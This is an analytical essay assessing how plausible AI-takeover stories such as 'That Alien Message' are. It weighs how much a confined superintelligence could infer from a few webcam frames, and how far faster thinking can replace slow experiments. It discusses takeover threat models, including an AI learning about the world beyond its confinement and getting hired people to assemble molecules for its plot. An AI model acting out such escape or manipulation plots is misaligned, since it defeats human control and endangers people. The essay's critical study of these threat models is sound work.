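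Stories are also good at conveying scale. Few people can grasp a ratio of 60 billion to one, but most can imagine almost 4,000 years passing while someone hesitates for two seconds. This use needs no outside support for the first step, because the reader is not inferring that the fast side would win. But the writer must choose the numbers honestly. At MIRI's ratio of a million to one, only 23 days would pass during the same hesitation, and a reader used to the larger figure will overestimate what the smaller one allows.

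A story alone is a very weak argument that an AI takeover is likely. The first step of such an argument always needs outside evidence about how much a mind can learn from little data, how many experiments it can skip and how well cleverness does against opponents who control more resources. Yudkowsky and Soares accept the general point when they say that the first part of their book has to make the case. But their claim that almost all paths end in the same place is about likelihood, so they cannot defend it by saying that Sable was only an illustration.

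## How much a mind can learn from little evidence

The boldest claim about learning in *That Alien Message* is that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. Yudkowsky says it might still prefer Newton's theory, but relativity would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". The first frame might be enough if it also showed a bent blade of grass. He reasons that mathematicians often invent structures before physicists need them, as Bernhard Riemann did with the curved geometry that Einstein later used. A mind that already knew enough mathematics would need the pictures only to choose among theories it could already write down.

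If he is right, people who show a confined AI almost anything have told it a great deal about the world outside.

### What one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky points out that when a learner spreads its belief over many hypotheses, one new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability.

To see why, suppose each hypothesis says definitely whether the next bit will be 0 or 1, and the hypotheses that say 1 hold a share p of the probability. A 1 then arrives with probability p and eliminates the other 1 − p. A 0 arrives with probability 1 − p and eliminates p. On average the bit eliminates

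p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p),

which is largest when p is one half, and then equals one half. If p is 0.99, a surprising 0 would eliminate 99% of the probability, but it comes only one time in a hundred, so the average is just under 2%.

This limit is generous, since twenty bits that each halve the number of remaining hypotheses can pick out one from about a million. A single uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, has more than seven million bits. Most of these are redundant given their neighbours, though, and Yudkowsky notes that a redundant message carries no more information than its compressed version. A bit also gives no information about a quantity with which it has no correlation.

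Solomonoff induction adds a starting point by specifying which hypotheses to consider and how likely each is before any data arrive. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could output the data. A program of L bits gets an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A theory 100 bits longer than its rival starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely, and it catches up once the data have proved 2¹⁰⁰ times more probable under it than under the rival. A hundred bits of the right kind would be enough for that, and a frame has millions of bits. Yudkowsky is surely right that his fictional physicists, who take decades over a handful of pictures, come nowhere near this ideal.

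But the same formalism undermines the apple example. If two theories predict exactly the same pixels, every new frame multiplies both weights by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes, however many frames there are. A video of the apple can therefore increase the weight of relativity relative to Newton's theory only if the two theories predict visibly different videos.

### Three frames of a falling apple

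Suppose the apple's heights in the first three frames, filmed at 30 frames a second, are x₁, x₂ and x₃. If the apple kept a steady speed, x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ would be zero. Because it accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, this quantity has a size of 9.8 × (1/30)² metres, or about 1.1 cm. The learner can infer the acceleration only from that 1.1 cm difference.

Suppose the camera locates the apple to within about 1 mm in each frame. The errors combine to √(1² + 2² + 1²) mm, or about 2.4 mm, which makes the acceleration uncertain by about 22%. The learner also needs a fourth frame to begin checking whether the acceleration is constant, because some constant-acceleration path fits any three heights exactly.

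| Frames seen | What the apple's heights reveal | Uncertainty in the acceleration, if it is constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A position | No estimate |
| 2 | An average speed | No estimate |
| 3 | One value for the acceleration | 22% |
| 4 | A first, rough check that it is constant | 9% |
| 10 | A good check | 0.8% |

The check is rough, because after four frames the acceleration could change by a third from one step to the next and still be within the error. The learner also does not know what a metre or a second is, so it can measure only in pixels, or in apple widths, per frame.

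Relativity changes the strength of gravity at the Earth's surface by about 0.7 parts in a billion. That would change a shift of 1.1 cm by eight trillionths of a metre, less than a tenth of the width of a hydrogen atom. Averaging over many falls would reduce the camera's error, but only by the square root of their number, so the learner would need about 10¹⁷ falls, which would take more than three billion years at one a second. Even then, the correction would look like a very slightly different strength of gravity, and the learner doesn't know what strength to expect.

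*SEQ RERUN That Alien Message*, a discussion page on the forum LessWrong, gives a milder summary of Yudkowsky's point, in which a civilisation works out "principles on the order of Galilean gravity" from one or two frames. Galileo's principle is that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate. Even this claim is too strong if the apple's motion is the only evidence, since two frames give a speed but no acceleration. The civilisation would have to infer the acceleration from something else in the picture.

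### The Earth is not in the picture

titotal takes the passage to mean that the frames would make Newton's law of gravity one of the likeliest theories, and relativity a fairly likely one. On this reading, the first few frames do teach a lot. The second could suggest solid objects in three-dimensional space, because the markings near the middle of a turning apple move more than those near its edge. The third brings in acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, and frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. A 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on records no more about a room than a toy camera does.

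The video gives no sign that masses attract each other. Two apples falling side by side speed up together and do not visibly move closer. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against Newton's law of gravity. To keep his law, the learner would have to suppose that there is an object off screen some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, with its centre millions of times farther away than the apples are. The same frames also fit simpler ideas, such as that the ground pulls on everything equally, that objects speed up by nature, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship. Even if the learner assumed that masses attract, the video would not show that the force falls with the square of the distance. Under Newton's law, raising an apple by a metre weakens the Earth's pull by three parts in ten million, which is too little for any webcam to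 detect.

titotal illustrates the problem with two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, and makes a slip. The force between them is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons. titotal uses roughly the same number for the acceleration, but dividing the force by 0.1 kg gives 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared, about ten times as much. Alone in a vacuum, the apples would meet after some 30 hours instead of titotal's five days. In ten seconds each would move just over a billionth of a metre, where titotal has a tenth of that. The conclusion survives easily, because a camera with an error of 1 mm is still too coarse by a factor of several hundred thousand. On titotal's figures, a gentle breeze also pushes an apple about seven billion times harder than the other apple pulls it.

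Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a room in the 1790s, using lead balls of about 160 kg, a bar hung from a wire that twisted under tiny forces, and an enclosure to keep out draughts. As titotal observes, nobody performs such an experiment by accident. Evidence for relativity over Newton's theory came from astronomy. One piece was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. titotal puts it at 38 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but the usual figure is about 43, which Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) also gives. Another was the bending of starlight by the Sun, which astronomers measured during the eclipse of 1919.

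Near the end of the essay, titotal admits that its pictures of the apple and the grass are computer graphics, drawn by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A learner that deduced relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

### Relativity as one hypothesis on a list

The essay's critics have a good reply to part of this. Yudkowsky wrote that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory, and a hypothesis can be considered without any evidence in its favour if it is simple enough. Einstein trusted his theory before the eclipse observations tested it. Two centuries earlier, Leibniz had objected to Newton's absolute space on general principles, without new data. titotal's spaceship example also supports the reply, since Einstein started from the thought that someone inside a closed, accelerating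 box could not tell acceleration from gravity. A mind that considered the spaceship hypothesis would already have one of relativity's main ideas.

Einstein's equation is short for a mind that finds curved geometry as natural as we find flat geometry, and we may be wrong to assume that flat space needs no description. titotal replied that anyone programming a falling apple would leave out both theories of gravity and just make it accelerate at a constant rate. This reply conflates a program's length with its running time. A programmer cares about both, but Solomonoff induction counts only length. Still, titotal is right that constant acceleration takes a shorter program than either theory if the program has to account only for the motion. titotal granted that relativity might be the simplest choice for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light and electromagnetism, but three frames of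 an apple provide none of that knowledge.

The defence is stronger if the program has to account for the whole picture, including the apple's skin, the grass and the camera. The shortest way to produce it might be to write down the true laws of our universe and then specify where and when to look. Relativity would then be part of the best explanation. But specifying where to look, and which of countless possible histories took place, may take more bits than drawing an apple directly. Nobody knows which program is shorter, or could run the one that starts from the laws of the universe.

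The size of the gap matters. If relativity takes ten bits more than its best rival, it starts with odds of about one in a thousand, and an attentive mind would keep considering it. If it takes a hundred more, the odds are about one in 10³⁰, and many other theories would rank above it. The weak reading of Yudkowsky's sentence may well be true, then, but it helps the superintelligence very little. titotal's test is whether a mind could do anything useful with what it learned from the frames, and it can do little with a theory it has no reason to prefer to thousands of others. The stories need the stronger reading, in which the AI can work out from scant data which theory to act on.

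As titotal concedes, an actual AI would hardly ever need to work out physics from a falling apple, because it could read a physics textbook. The example therefore matters mainly as a test of how much a mind can work out when no textbook exists, for instance about a new disease or a particular person's intentions.

### An alien message, decoded in two days

In the summer of 2022, LessWrong readers tried a task similar to the one in Yudkowsky's story. *contest an alien message* gave them an unexplained binary file, supposedly forwarded by a friend at NASA, and about two weeks to describe the process that generated it. The organiser accepted that the task in the story might be easy for Solomonoff induction, but wanted to see whether minds with limited computing power could manage something like it. The readers worked together and solved the puzzle in two days.

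They first noticed a pattern in the bytes that repeated every eight places. Someone then read each group of eight as a decimal number in the standard computer format and got 2,095 numbers between −4 and 4.2. Some numbers were immediately followed by their negatives, and others were exactly half of an earlier number. The winner found the rule from these clues. The list begins 1.3, 2.1, −0.5, and a pointer moves along it. If either of the next two numbers is larger than 2, ignoring its sign, half of the first goes on the end of the list. Otherwise three numbers go on the end: the product of the two plus one, the first minus the second, and the second minus the first.

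The winning program is about 460 characters long and reproduces all 16,760 bytes exactly. The program is less than 3% of the original file's size, whereas ordinary zip software had shrunk the file only to 59%. This counts in Yudkowsky's favour, because people with no idea what the data were about found nearly all the structure in them.

The puzzle was easier than learning from a webcam, though, because the file was a complete and exact record in which every number followed from one or two earlier numbers that the solvers could also see. The apple video never shows the Earth's mass or the distance to its centre. One participant, who had argued beforehand that nobody could decode an arbitrary file, complained that the organiser had used a trivial encoding. The solvers also already knew the number format, and aliens would presumably use a different one.

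In another LessWrong puzzle, decoding a picture turned out to be much easier than learning about the thing in it. Someone disguised a photograph of a bismuth crystal as readings from an alien sensor, with added noise and an odd number format. A solver recovered the picture and even the rule that produced the noise. But the best compression still came from general-purpose software, and the solver said that the compressed version would contain no useful representation of the crystal.

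*Challenge*, a sequel to the first contest, shows that computation can limit what a mind learns, even when the data contain enough information. Its file comes from a program about as short as the first one, but the program runs for nearly ten minutes on a laptop. Its creator would be "shocked" if anyone found the program. A 460-character program is one of about 2³⁶⁸⁰ possible strings of that length, far more than any computer could try. The first contest's solvers avoided this search because they could tell from each partial pattern that they were getting closer. But a program can scramble its output so thoroughly that no partial pattern is visible, and then the solver learns nothing until the whole answer is right. Good encryption works this way. Data may therefore contain plenty of information, in Solomonoff's sense, that no physically possible mind could extract.

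We don't know whether the laws of nature are more like the first file or the second. Physicists have found them one piece at a time, with falling bodies before planets and planets before relativity, which suggests that a partly correct theory can be recognized as progress. But they found many of those pieces by building equipment that isolated single effects.

### Machines that have not heard of Einstein

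*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They gave an AI model many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would arrive at universal gravitation. The model learned something about the orbits, but it came up with different laws of gravity for different systems, and each was wrong.

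That model had enough data. Solomonoff induction would have strongly favoured one short law over a separate law for every system, so the failure comes from how the model learns. The failure is evidence against assuming that a system good at prediction will find the simple underlying law, but it is much weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might learn quite differently.

A second kind of test trains a model only on old text. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis proposed training a language model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it would discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. 张 reports that an independent researcher, Michael Hla, tried something similar with text from before 1900. Hla gave the model a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about the accelerating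 box. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, and imitated the style of old physics without following the reasoning.

Hla's model is far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* lists 3.29 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. *GPT-1905*, a sister model of the same size with a slightly later cutoff, was trained on about 40 billion tokens, or pieces of words. A failure at this scale is weak evidence of what a much larger model would do, even one trained on the same books.

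A success would also be hard to trust, because later knowledge leaks into the training data. Hla's standard version includes some text from after 1900, so a separate version leaves it out. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a larger model by Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford, with 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. 张 reports that it sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly, because old documents carry wrong dates and digital collections mix in newer material.

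*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two tests for such leaks, both using 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. The first measures how improbable a description of each event is under the model, which should increase for events after the cutoff. In the second, the model answers direct questions about the events, and a correct answer about one after the cutoff means that later information leaked into its training data. These tests catch leaks about well-known events, but a single page about curved space could spoil the relativity experiment without being detected.

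Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that scale alone would help. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that finding patterns in data cannot explain Einstein's discovery of general relativity, because the relevant data were so scarce. According to The Decoder's summary, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Newton's theory agreed very well with observation, and astronomers had attributed Mercury's odd orbit to an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, so a system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce. Zahavy accepts that a language model could probably derive relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but thinks the hard part was the leap to those assumptions.

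Einstein's example complicates both Zahavy's and Yudkowsky's arguments. It shows that a mind can reach the right theory before the decisive evidence arrives, as Yudkowsky says. But while Einstein had few observations that contradicted Newton, he had plenty of other evidence. He had two centuries of astronomy, the equations of electromagnetism and his own earlier theory of space and time, and he needed to make them fit together. Conflicts among these well-tested theories were a rich source of evidence, and a machine could look for such conflicts too.

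AI has produced new ideas in mathematics since Zahavy wrote. In May 2026 it refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan calls the refutation real conceptual progress. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's assumption that a superintelligence would have all the mathematics it needed. But a mathematical proof holds whatever the universe is like, while Science 2.0 points out that a flawless physical theory can describe a universe other than ours.

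Two newer proposals are meant to make the tests fairer. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an expert committee choose a past breakthrough without telling the system's developers which one, then give the system everything known before it and nothing from after. The secrecy would prevent developers from preparing for one famous case, though the committee would still have to keep later knowledge out of the material.

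Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) avoids leaks by testing AI on invented scientific laws, so the answers aren't in any book. In ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), a system named Albert explores five simulated worlds, covering physics, chemistry, genetics, ecology and cause and effect, whose hidden rules are unlike the Earth's. ARIA found that the leading models had improved sharply over the previous six months, though unevenly across the worlds. Its summary gives no scores. Unlike the mind behind the webcam, Albert can choose its own experiments, see the results and try again.

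## How far thinking can replace experiments, materials and time

ARIA tests Albert in simulated worlds, which leave out the slowest part of science, the wait between experiments. Albert can repeat an experiment as often as the computer allows, while a biologist may have to wait a week for cells to grow before trying again. Kelly complains that stories based on thinkism skip such waits. How much the waits matter depends mainly on how much of a project is thinking.

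### The slow part sets the limit

Suppose thinking takes up a share f of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The other work still needs 1 − f of the original time and the thinking needs f/s, so the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If thinking makes up 90% of a project and becomes a thousand times faster, the project goes about 9.9 times as fast. If thinking makes up half, the project goes only about twice as fast.

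| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the first two rows, thinking 60 billion times as fast is hardly better than thinking a thousand times as fast. A storyteller who wants a larger effect has to show that thinking makes up more of the work.

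In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), the economist Benjamin Jones also takes budgets into account. He starts with American research spending, about a third of which goes on things other than people, such as equipment, materials and buildings. If all the work in that third became instant and free, research would be 1.5 times as fast under Amdahl's law. Jones gets 2.25 times as fast for bottlenecks of the same strength, because a laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining work. That work then has 1.5 times the resources, and 1.5 × 1.5 is 2.25. If AI can do only half of the non-human work, and the other half still needs microscopes and particle accelerators, research becomes only 1.44 times as fast.

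The higher figures hold only if spending more money speeds up the work. It often does, since a second microscope shortens the queue for the first. But more money can't make a cell divide sooner, and the simple formula gives a better estimate for that kind of wait.

Jones then supposes that a superintelligence takes over tasks from human researchers too. Research can go at most four times as fast if it takes over a quarter of those tasks, about ten times as fast if it takes over half, and 225 times as fast if it takes over 90%. The range of tasks an AI can do therefore matters much more than how well it does them. As evidence that bottlenecks are this strong, Jones cites a study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific fields, though it compared teams of people and did not look at machines. He also notes that in his own field, economics, a computer now does in a minute a regression that would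 take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced dramatically faster as a result. That is good evidence about a tool that does one task, but weaker evidence about a mind that could do nearly all of them at once.

### Fewer and better experiments

Amdahl's law treats the slow part as fixed, but a cleverer scientist may need fewer experiments to reach the same answer. If a better mind needs only one experiment where people need e, the speed-up becomes

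1 / ((1 − f)/e + f/s).

If a project is half thinking and half experiments, making the thinking a thousand times faster only about doubles the project's speed. If the mind also needs only a fifth of the experiments, the project goes about ten times as fast. This is the best reply to Kelly, because the gain is large even though experiments are still slow.

How large e can be depends on what the mind already knows. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 drugs works, all are equally likely, and a test on a mixture shows whether the working drug is in it. Each test can halve the list, so ten tests are enough to find the drug, and fewer can't guarantee finding it. A mind that had narrowed the list to eight by reading would need three tests, and it would need none only if it already knew the answer. Cleverness saves less time when a laboratory can test all 1,000 drugs at once, since one round then finds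 the drug. It helps most when the laboratory is small, or when each experiment has to wait for the result of the last.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a small comparison between a scientist and an AI system. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis (scarring). He chose two from his own knowledge of the field, and Co-Scientist, an AI system that proposes and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs helped and neither of Peltz's did. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If two of the five drugs work and the five are split at random into a group of three and a group of two, both working drugs will land in the group of three 30% of the time.

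The same article describes the work of José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Before they published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it gave him five possible explanations, with the team's own at the top. Starting with that explanation would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to prove it.

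A mind can also reduce the need for new experiments by getting more out of old ones. The physicist Matthew Schwartz tried this with Anthropic's AI model, Claude. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes looking for problems that suit the model and building a toolkit for exact calculations that proved useful in many fields. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist*, this led to 36 manuscripts across 18 fields in three months. One of them analysed 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations and found evidence of gene conversion, in which one stretch of DNA overwrites a similar one. Existing data evidently contain discoveries that nobody has had time to make, though Kelly may be right to argue that the existing literature lacks the data needed to understand ageing. Many of the model's findings were correct but dull, however. An ecologist said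 that one would probably "be met with a shrug", and helped to turn it into something better. Schwartz still thinks that real progress depends on gathering and checking data.

### Two estimates of how tight the bottlenecks are

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, points out that hiring more pilots does not help an air force that has run out of planes (the passage is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, 2024). He suggests asking similarly about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and what else runs short when intelligence is plentiful. His list of other factors includes the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and habits, and the laws of physics.

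The website AI for Less Suffering quotes Amodei's estimate that powerful AI could speed up biological discoveries at least tenfold, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. By Amdahl's law, thinking at 100 times human speed makes biology ten times faster only if thinking takes up 91% of the time. At 10 times human speed, thinking would have to take up all of it. Amodei can answer that a million copies would divide the thinking among them and design better experiments. He gives the example of CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists had known about since the 1980s. They took some 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes, and an AI might have seen it sooner. The example is a good one, but we remember CRISPR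 because the idea worked, and there is no list of equally promising ideas that would have failed in the laboratory.

Amodei expects factors other than intelligence to limit AI heavily at first, and AI to find ways around many of them later. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his later essay about the dangers of AI, repeats his definition of powerful AI unchanged.

His own company has since published more cautious figures. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), of which Jones is a lead author, analyses about 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026 and estimates how much AI could speed up different fields. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles with present AI abilities, and would rise at most 15 or 16 times if AI did every step that isn't physical. Jones and the other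 researchers call these scenarios, not forecasts. If the automated steps took no time, a sixteenfold ceiling would leave about 6% of the work unautomated under Amdahl's law, or 25% in Jones's model with its movable budget. Statistics and computer science need few laboratories, so a tenfold gain in biology looks hard to reach unless AI also greatly reduces the number of experiments.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the tightest bottlenecks come after the research is finished. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and adopting those products. Where mistakes are dangerous, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and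 regulators limit how fast it spreads. If a new medical technology took three years to invent and 27 to spread, inventing it instantly would still leave it 27 years from general use, instead of 30.

According to O'Reilly, Narayanan also pointed out that about a year after the first "reasoning" models appeared, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users were using them on a given day. This shows that people can ignore a useful tool. But a company can change this habit by switching a default setting, and it can't change drug trials that way.

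In a companion essay published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers who had come round to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, that they might have misunderstood it. The argument is about adoption and doesn't depend on how good the next model is, so the impressive mathematics of 2026 doesn't refute it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* instead disputes the inference from "the effects arrive gradually" to "AI resembles earlier technologies". A technology can have gradual effects and still behave unlike any before it.

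Amodei's estimate is about making discoveries and Narayanan and Kapoor's is about using them, so both could be right. Neither is about an AI that breaks the rules. The caretakers in *That Alien Message* do not wait for a regulator to approve their vials or for customers to get used to them. Most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, and the human rules on Amodei's list, would barely slow such a plot, but the physical delays would remain.

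A takeover might also succeed even if progress were far slower than the stories assume. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with mathematics advancing faster and drug development more slowly. People would not speed up with it, so for those trying to keep control, a tenfold acceleration would be like living through the ordinary pace of change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

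### Mathematics, where almost nothing has to wait

Mathematics needs almost no experiments or materials, so the results of 2026 are the best evidence so far of what machine thinking can do on tasks that are nearly all thinking. In May, AI refuted a conjecture of Erdős's. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* lists what followed. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems with a million-dollar prize each. A month later it released 706 significant results at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently suggested 2050 as a date for a proof with AI's help.

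Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He chose the line of attack, and Claude proposed and developed arguments, far outpacing him towards the end. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) counts the Riemann hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing problems that people have solved with AI since September.

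These results settle one part of the dispute by showing that the returns to thinking in mathematics are very high and that extra thinking did not stop helping just above the human level. It is less clear how much of the gain comes from deeper ideas and how much from patience and breadth. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, found that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis contained many familiar ideas that people had toyed with but never managed to put together. A system that has read very widely and does not tire has an obvious advantage in combining such ideas.

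Mathematical results can also be tested unusually quickly. Six weeks of work took one day to check, so thinking would make up about 98% of the project even if that day were a fixed delay. The checking is also computation, and could get faster too. Mathematicians will need much longer to understand the proof. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports Fields Medal winner James Maynard's observation that no human fully understands it yet. But an AI could use the theorem without waiting for them.

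Understanding AI raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend much beyond mathematics and programming, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in number theory and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the design of better AI. His condition doesn't account for how long a test takes. Doctors can definitely test whether a drug extends life, but the answer takes years, and an AI cannot practise on millions of such answers as it can on proofs. His claim is plausible for programs and chip layouts, where a computer does most of the testing, but for it to apply to the vials in his story, the AI would need a quick substitute for chemical experiments.

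### Hands, cells and untested ideas

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI advice in a biology laboratory, which had a disappointing result. The trial recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without some of their usual safety filters.

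Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With nine successes in all, the trial could not have detected a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with more of them reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

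Advice helped with growing human cells, which is largely a matter of following instructions; 69% of the AI group succeeded, against 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner on average. Another task required participants to order the right pieces of DNA. The AI group sent its first orders sooner but was no more likely to get them right, because the models often gave wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part was seeing how to do something by hand.

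Models have improved a great deal since, and better models should give wrong sequences less often. The trial is also harder than the corresponding step of *That Alien Message*, in which professional laboratories make the molecules and the hired alien only mixes them. Still, the trial is a reason not to assume that a mind with the right knowledge can easily get untrained people to carry out its plans.

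AI seems to be producing ideas faster than scientists can test them. According to Google DeepMind, many scientists already struggle to get enough time in experimental facilities, and it expects the shortage to get worse as AI supplies more hypotheses. It adds that the gap between proposing ideas and testing them is widening in most fields. Amdahl's law would lead us to expect this when only the thinking gets faster. DeepMind's article draws on conversations with ten of its own researchers and engineers, so this is an informed impression rather than a measurement. Having more ideas than anyone can test is also no loss if the best ones are better than before. In *Google on how AI will extend researchers* (Buntz, 2025), Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Co-Scientist at Google, said the difficulty was shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run.

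Records of how scientists use AI support the same conclusion. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. In Anthropic's data, researchers hardly used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. So AI has mostly sped up the parts of science already done in words and code.

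Robots could change this. Google DeepMind and several other companies are building automated laboratories, which would work through the night and shorten the queue. But DeepMind's own article says that these laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suited only to some fields. It also says that cells and chemical reactions will still take time, and concludes that "the lab sets the pace" for much of science.

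Suppose a thousand AI agents search DNA databases for a day and find the genes for what looks like a new kind of enzyme. They have done 24,000 hours of searching, about twelve years of full-time work for one person. But they can only guess what the enzyme does until somebody makes and tests it, which takes as long as it would have if a person had found the genes.

### From a folded protein to a working machine

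One step of the 2008 plots has since come true. In *That Alien Message*, the humans spend a century thinking about the alien version of protein folding, and in the plot that Kelly mocked, the AI needs a few hours. In both stories, enough thought solves the problem. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, released in 2020, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment, and members of the team won a Nobel Prize. Deccan Chronicle's *Modern AI Tools Cutting Research Time, Says Google DeepMind Official* reports that AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins and that more than three million researchers use it.

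AlphaFold learned to predict protein shapes from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had measured and stored in a public archive since 1971, rather than working them out from the laws of physics. Many of those structures each took months to measure. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from different species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, so each comparison draws on millions of years of evolution.

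Kelly was therefore right that the answer depended on slow experiments, and the storytellers were right that a machine could compute the rest. Researchers had already done the experiments, and the archive was free to download. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds the same pattern more widely, as AI's clearest breakthroughs came in fields that already had good collections of data. An AI in a new story could skip this step by using AlphaFold. In a field with no such archive, it would have to wait for somebody to build one.

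Getting from a predicted shape to a machine that builds other machines takes much more. A designer has to work in reverse, starting with a shape and finding a sequence that folds into it. People have made progress on this too, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. But a working part also has to move in the right way, hold on to some molecules and ignore others, and survive in whatever liquid surrounds it. Jones notes that cells also modify proteins chemically after making them, which changes what they do. He considers AlphaFold a huge gain on one task, but one that has not by itself sped up drug design very much.

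Physics allows machines that build molecules from instructions, since the ribosomes in every living cell assemble proteins this way. But ribosomes don't show that anyone could design such a machine and have it work the first time. Suppose a machine has 20 new parts, and each has an independent 90% chance of working as designed. Even if the parts fit together perfectly, the chance that all 20 work is only 12%. If each part has a 50% chance, the chance that all 20 work is about one in a million.

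A clever designer would design several versions of each part. With ten versions of each, and an even chance of any version being good, the designer would have at least one good version of all 20 parts 98% of the time. But there are 10²⁰ ways to choose one version of each part, and the designer can't tell from the sequences which versions are good, so somebody has to make them, test them and report back. One round of tests might be enough to find good versions of the parts, another would show whether they fit together, and more would follow if they didn't.

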